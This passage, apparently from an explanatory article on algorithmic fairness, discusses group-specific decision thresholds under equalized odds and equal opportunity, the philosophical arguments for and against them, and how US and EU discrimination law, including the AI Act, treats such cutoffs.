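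With c = 0.5, the rules have these meanings:

| Rule | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff: p of at least 0.5 | Record of at least −1 in group 1 and at least 1 in group 2 | Wealth of at least 0 in both groups |
| Equalized odds: p of at least 0.88 in group 1 and 0.12 in group 2 | Record of at least 0 in both groups | Wealth of at least 1 in group 1 and at least −1 in group 2 |

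The two groups' true positive rates are 98% and 50% under the common cutoff, and both are 84% under equalized odds. Equal opportunity leads to the same cutoffs here because the groups' ROC curves coincide.

In Scenario I, the very different cutoffs on p require the same financial record from everyone, while a common cutoff would require a better one from group 2. In Scenario II, the common cutoff requires the same of everyone. Which rule applies equal standards therefore depends on what causes the difference in repayment.

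Seeing all three features would not help the lender, because wealth equals the record plus A in this construction, and the data would still fit either explanation. The lender needs to know what the features mean and what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their criterion as a way to find possible problems. They write that neither satisfying nor violating it proves whether a system is fair.

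### What could justify different thresholds?

Philosophers distinguish between formal and substantive equality of opportunity. Formal equality requires decision makers to judge applicants only on relevant qualities. Substantive equality also requires that people have a fair chance to develop those qualities. Setting different thresholds for different groups appears to violate formal equality, but someone might defend it as a step towards substantive equality.

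In 2019, Hoda Heidari and her co-authors connected statistical fairness criteria to theories of equality of opportunity. They distinguish what a person is accountable for from circumstances that should not count, and show that several criteria follow from different ways of making this distinction. Equalized odds fits a Rawlsian theory if the outcome Y represents what people are accountable for, so the justification depends on that assumption. If poverty is the reason someone would not repay a loan, the equal opportunity criterion gives that person no claim to one.

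Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, apply this kind of reasoning to Hardt and colleagues' method. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts and her co-authors ask whether equal error rates remain a sign of fairness when software enforces them, and find that this depends on where the inequality arises.

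| Source of the inequality | Example | What group thresholds can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances | Poor schools hold back talented applicants | Compensate for the disadvantage, if its size is known |
| Biased measurement | Managers give women lower appraisals for the same work | Cancel the bias, if it lowers everyone's score by about the same amount |
| A less accurate model | Health indicators reveal a disease less well in men than in women | Equalize error rates, but not make the model more accurate |
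| Unequal consequences | A refusal does more harm to people who rarely get credit | Reflect the different costs of mistakes |

The case for different thresholds is clearest when measurement is biased. If biased appraisals lower every woman's score by five points, women must do better work than men to meet a common cutoff, and lowering their cutoff by five points restores the same standard. Different thresholds serve *formal* equality here. But cutoffs that equalize the TPRs need not differ by five points, and if the recorded outcome Y comes from the same appraisals, the TPRs are wrong. The medical programme has this problem. Black patients are much more likely to have at least five chronic conditions than white patients with the same predicted costs, probably because they have worse access to care. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting health instead of costs, as did the researchers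 who discovered the problem.

If the bias affects people unevenly, a lower cutoff does not correct it. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a disease that often causes no symptoms in one group. Doctors could treat more members of that group, but they would not know whom to treat, and the treatment has severe side effects.

The case for compensating for unjust circumstances also has limits. An algorithm that maximises accuracy under equalized odds does not account for the size of the injustice, so nothing ensures that it makes the right correction. The case also depends on who benefits from a positive decision. If a group has a higher risk of a disease because its members cannot get good food, requiring equal treatment rates would withhold preventive treatment from people who need it.

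Adjusting thresholds helps a group least when the model predicts poorly for it, because equalized odds then only makes decisions for the other group worse. Weerts and colleagues find this levelling down hard to justify in medicine, where a patient gains nothing when doctors misdiagnose somebody else. In hiring, a mistake about one candidate can open a place for another, so levelling down might be defensible if it compensates for past injustice. Even then, they object to lotteries that treat identical applicants differently, because the method does not limit how many people face them.

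Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, defend different thresholds but criticise treating fairness as an optimisation problem. They imagine a college that has to raise the share of dropouts among the women it admits to the level among men. It could lower the cutoff for women, which would admit many more, most of them capable. Or it could admit a few women who are sure to drop out, which would mean less work for its overworked staff. Both options equalise positive predictive values (PPVs), but Favier and Calders regard only the first as ethical.

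They call the second option cherry-picking, meaning unfairness within a group. They argue that treating groups differently may compensate for bias, but that this reason cannot justify treating members of the same group differently. They prove that under many combinations of objective and constraint, an optimal model must cherry-pick, even if nobody intends it. Maximising immediate utility under equal opportunity does not require cherry-picking, so this objection supports the 2016 paper's solution for equal opportunity but counts against its use of lotteries for equalized odds.

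Favier and Calders also warn that cherry-picking reinforces stereotypes, because colleagues will notice when the people selected from a group perform badly. Group cutoffs can have a milder version of this effect. In the two-group example, equal opportunity lowers the PPV in group 2, so a loan officer would see a larger share of that group's borrowers default.

Weerts and colleagues also ask who has the authority to make these choices. An engineer who chooses a fairness constraint is deciding how to distribute benefits and burdens, and they argue that the reasoning behind the choice should be public.

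### What American law allows

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and setting a different cutoff for each group is an open way of doing this. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group.

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds government bodies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific thresholds for detention would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts apply. For years, affirmative action in college admissions was the main example of a race-conscious policy that survived such review. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

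In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has since 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on these and other grounds in any part of a credit transaction. An ordinary American lender that used the race-specific cutoffs from the 2016 credit-score study would almost certainly break the law.

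Disparate impact doctrine, by contrast, gives companies a reason to reduce gaps between groups. The Supreme Court established it in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most black employees and had little to do with performance. The Court ruled against the requirement without asking whether the company intended to discriminate. A requirement that is necessary for the job remains legal even if it affects groups differently, so the doctrine does not require equal true positive rates. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates for pretrial risk tools, but it did not pass.

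The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its credit regulations, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. The federal changes weaken the pressure to close gaps between groups, but they do not make it legal to close them by using a different cutoff for each group.

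In a disparate-impact case, a court may ask whether the company could have reached its goal with less inequality. *Fairness vs Performance* offers its curve of best trade-offs as a benchmark for finding such a "less discriminatory alternative". But the rules on the curve generally use a different threshold for each group. The curve shows what is mathematically possible, and a company would still have to find a lawful alternative, such as a model with better features and one threshold for everyone.

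### What European law allows

European Union law makes a similar distinction. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive covers employment and services available to the public, including loans.

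A lower cutoff for one ethnic group treats members of other groups less favourably, so a lender would need an exception. The directive lets member states adopt "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted such exceptions narrowly in cases about sex. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave academic posts to adequately qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex. That rule resembles a lower cutoff for one group. European law also restricts using group membership to make predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums on the basis of statistics.

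The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient, and the provider must protect the sensitive data and delete them afterwards. A provider can therefore measure the TPR of each ethnic group and look for a better model. However, the provision does not create an exception to the ban on direct discrimination, so it does not by itself allow a lender to apply a different cutoff to each group.
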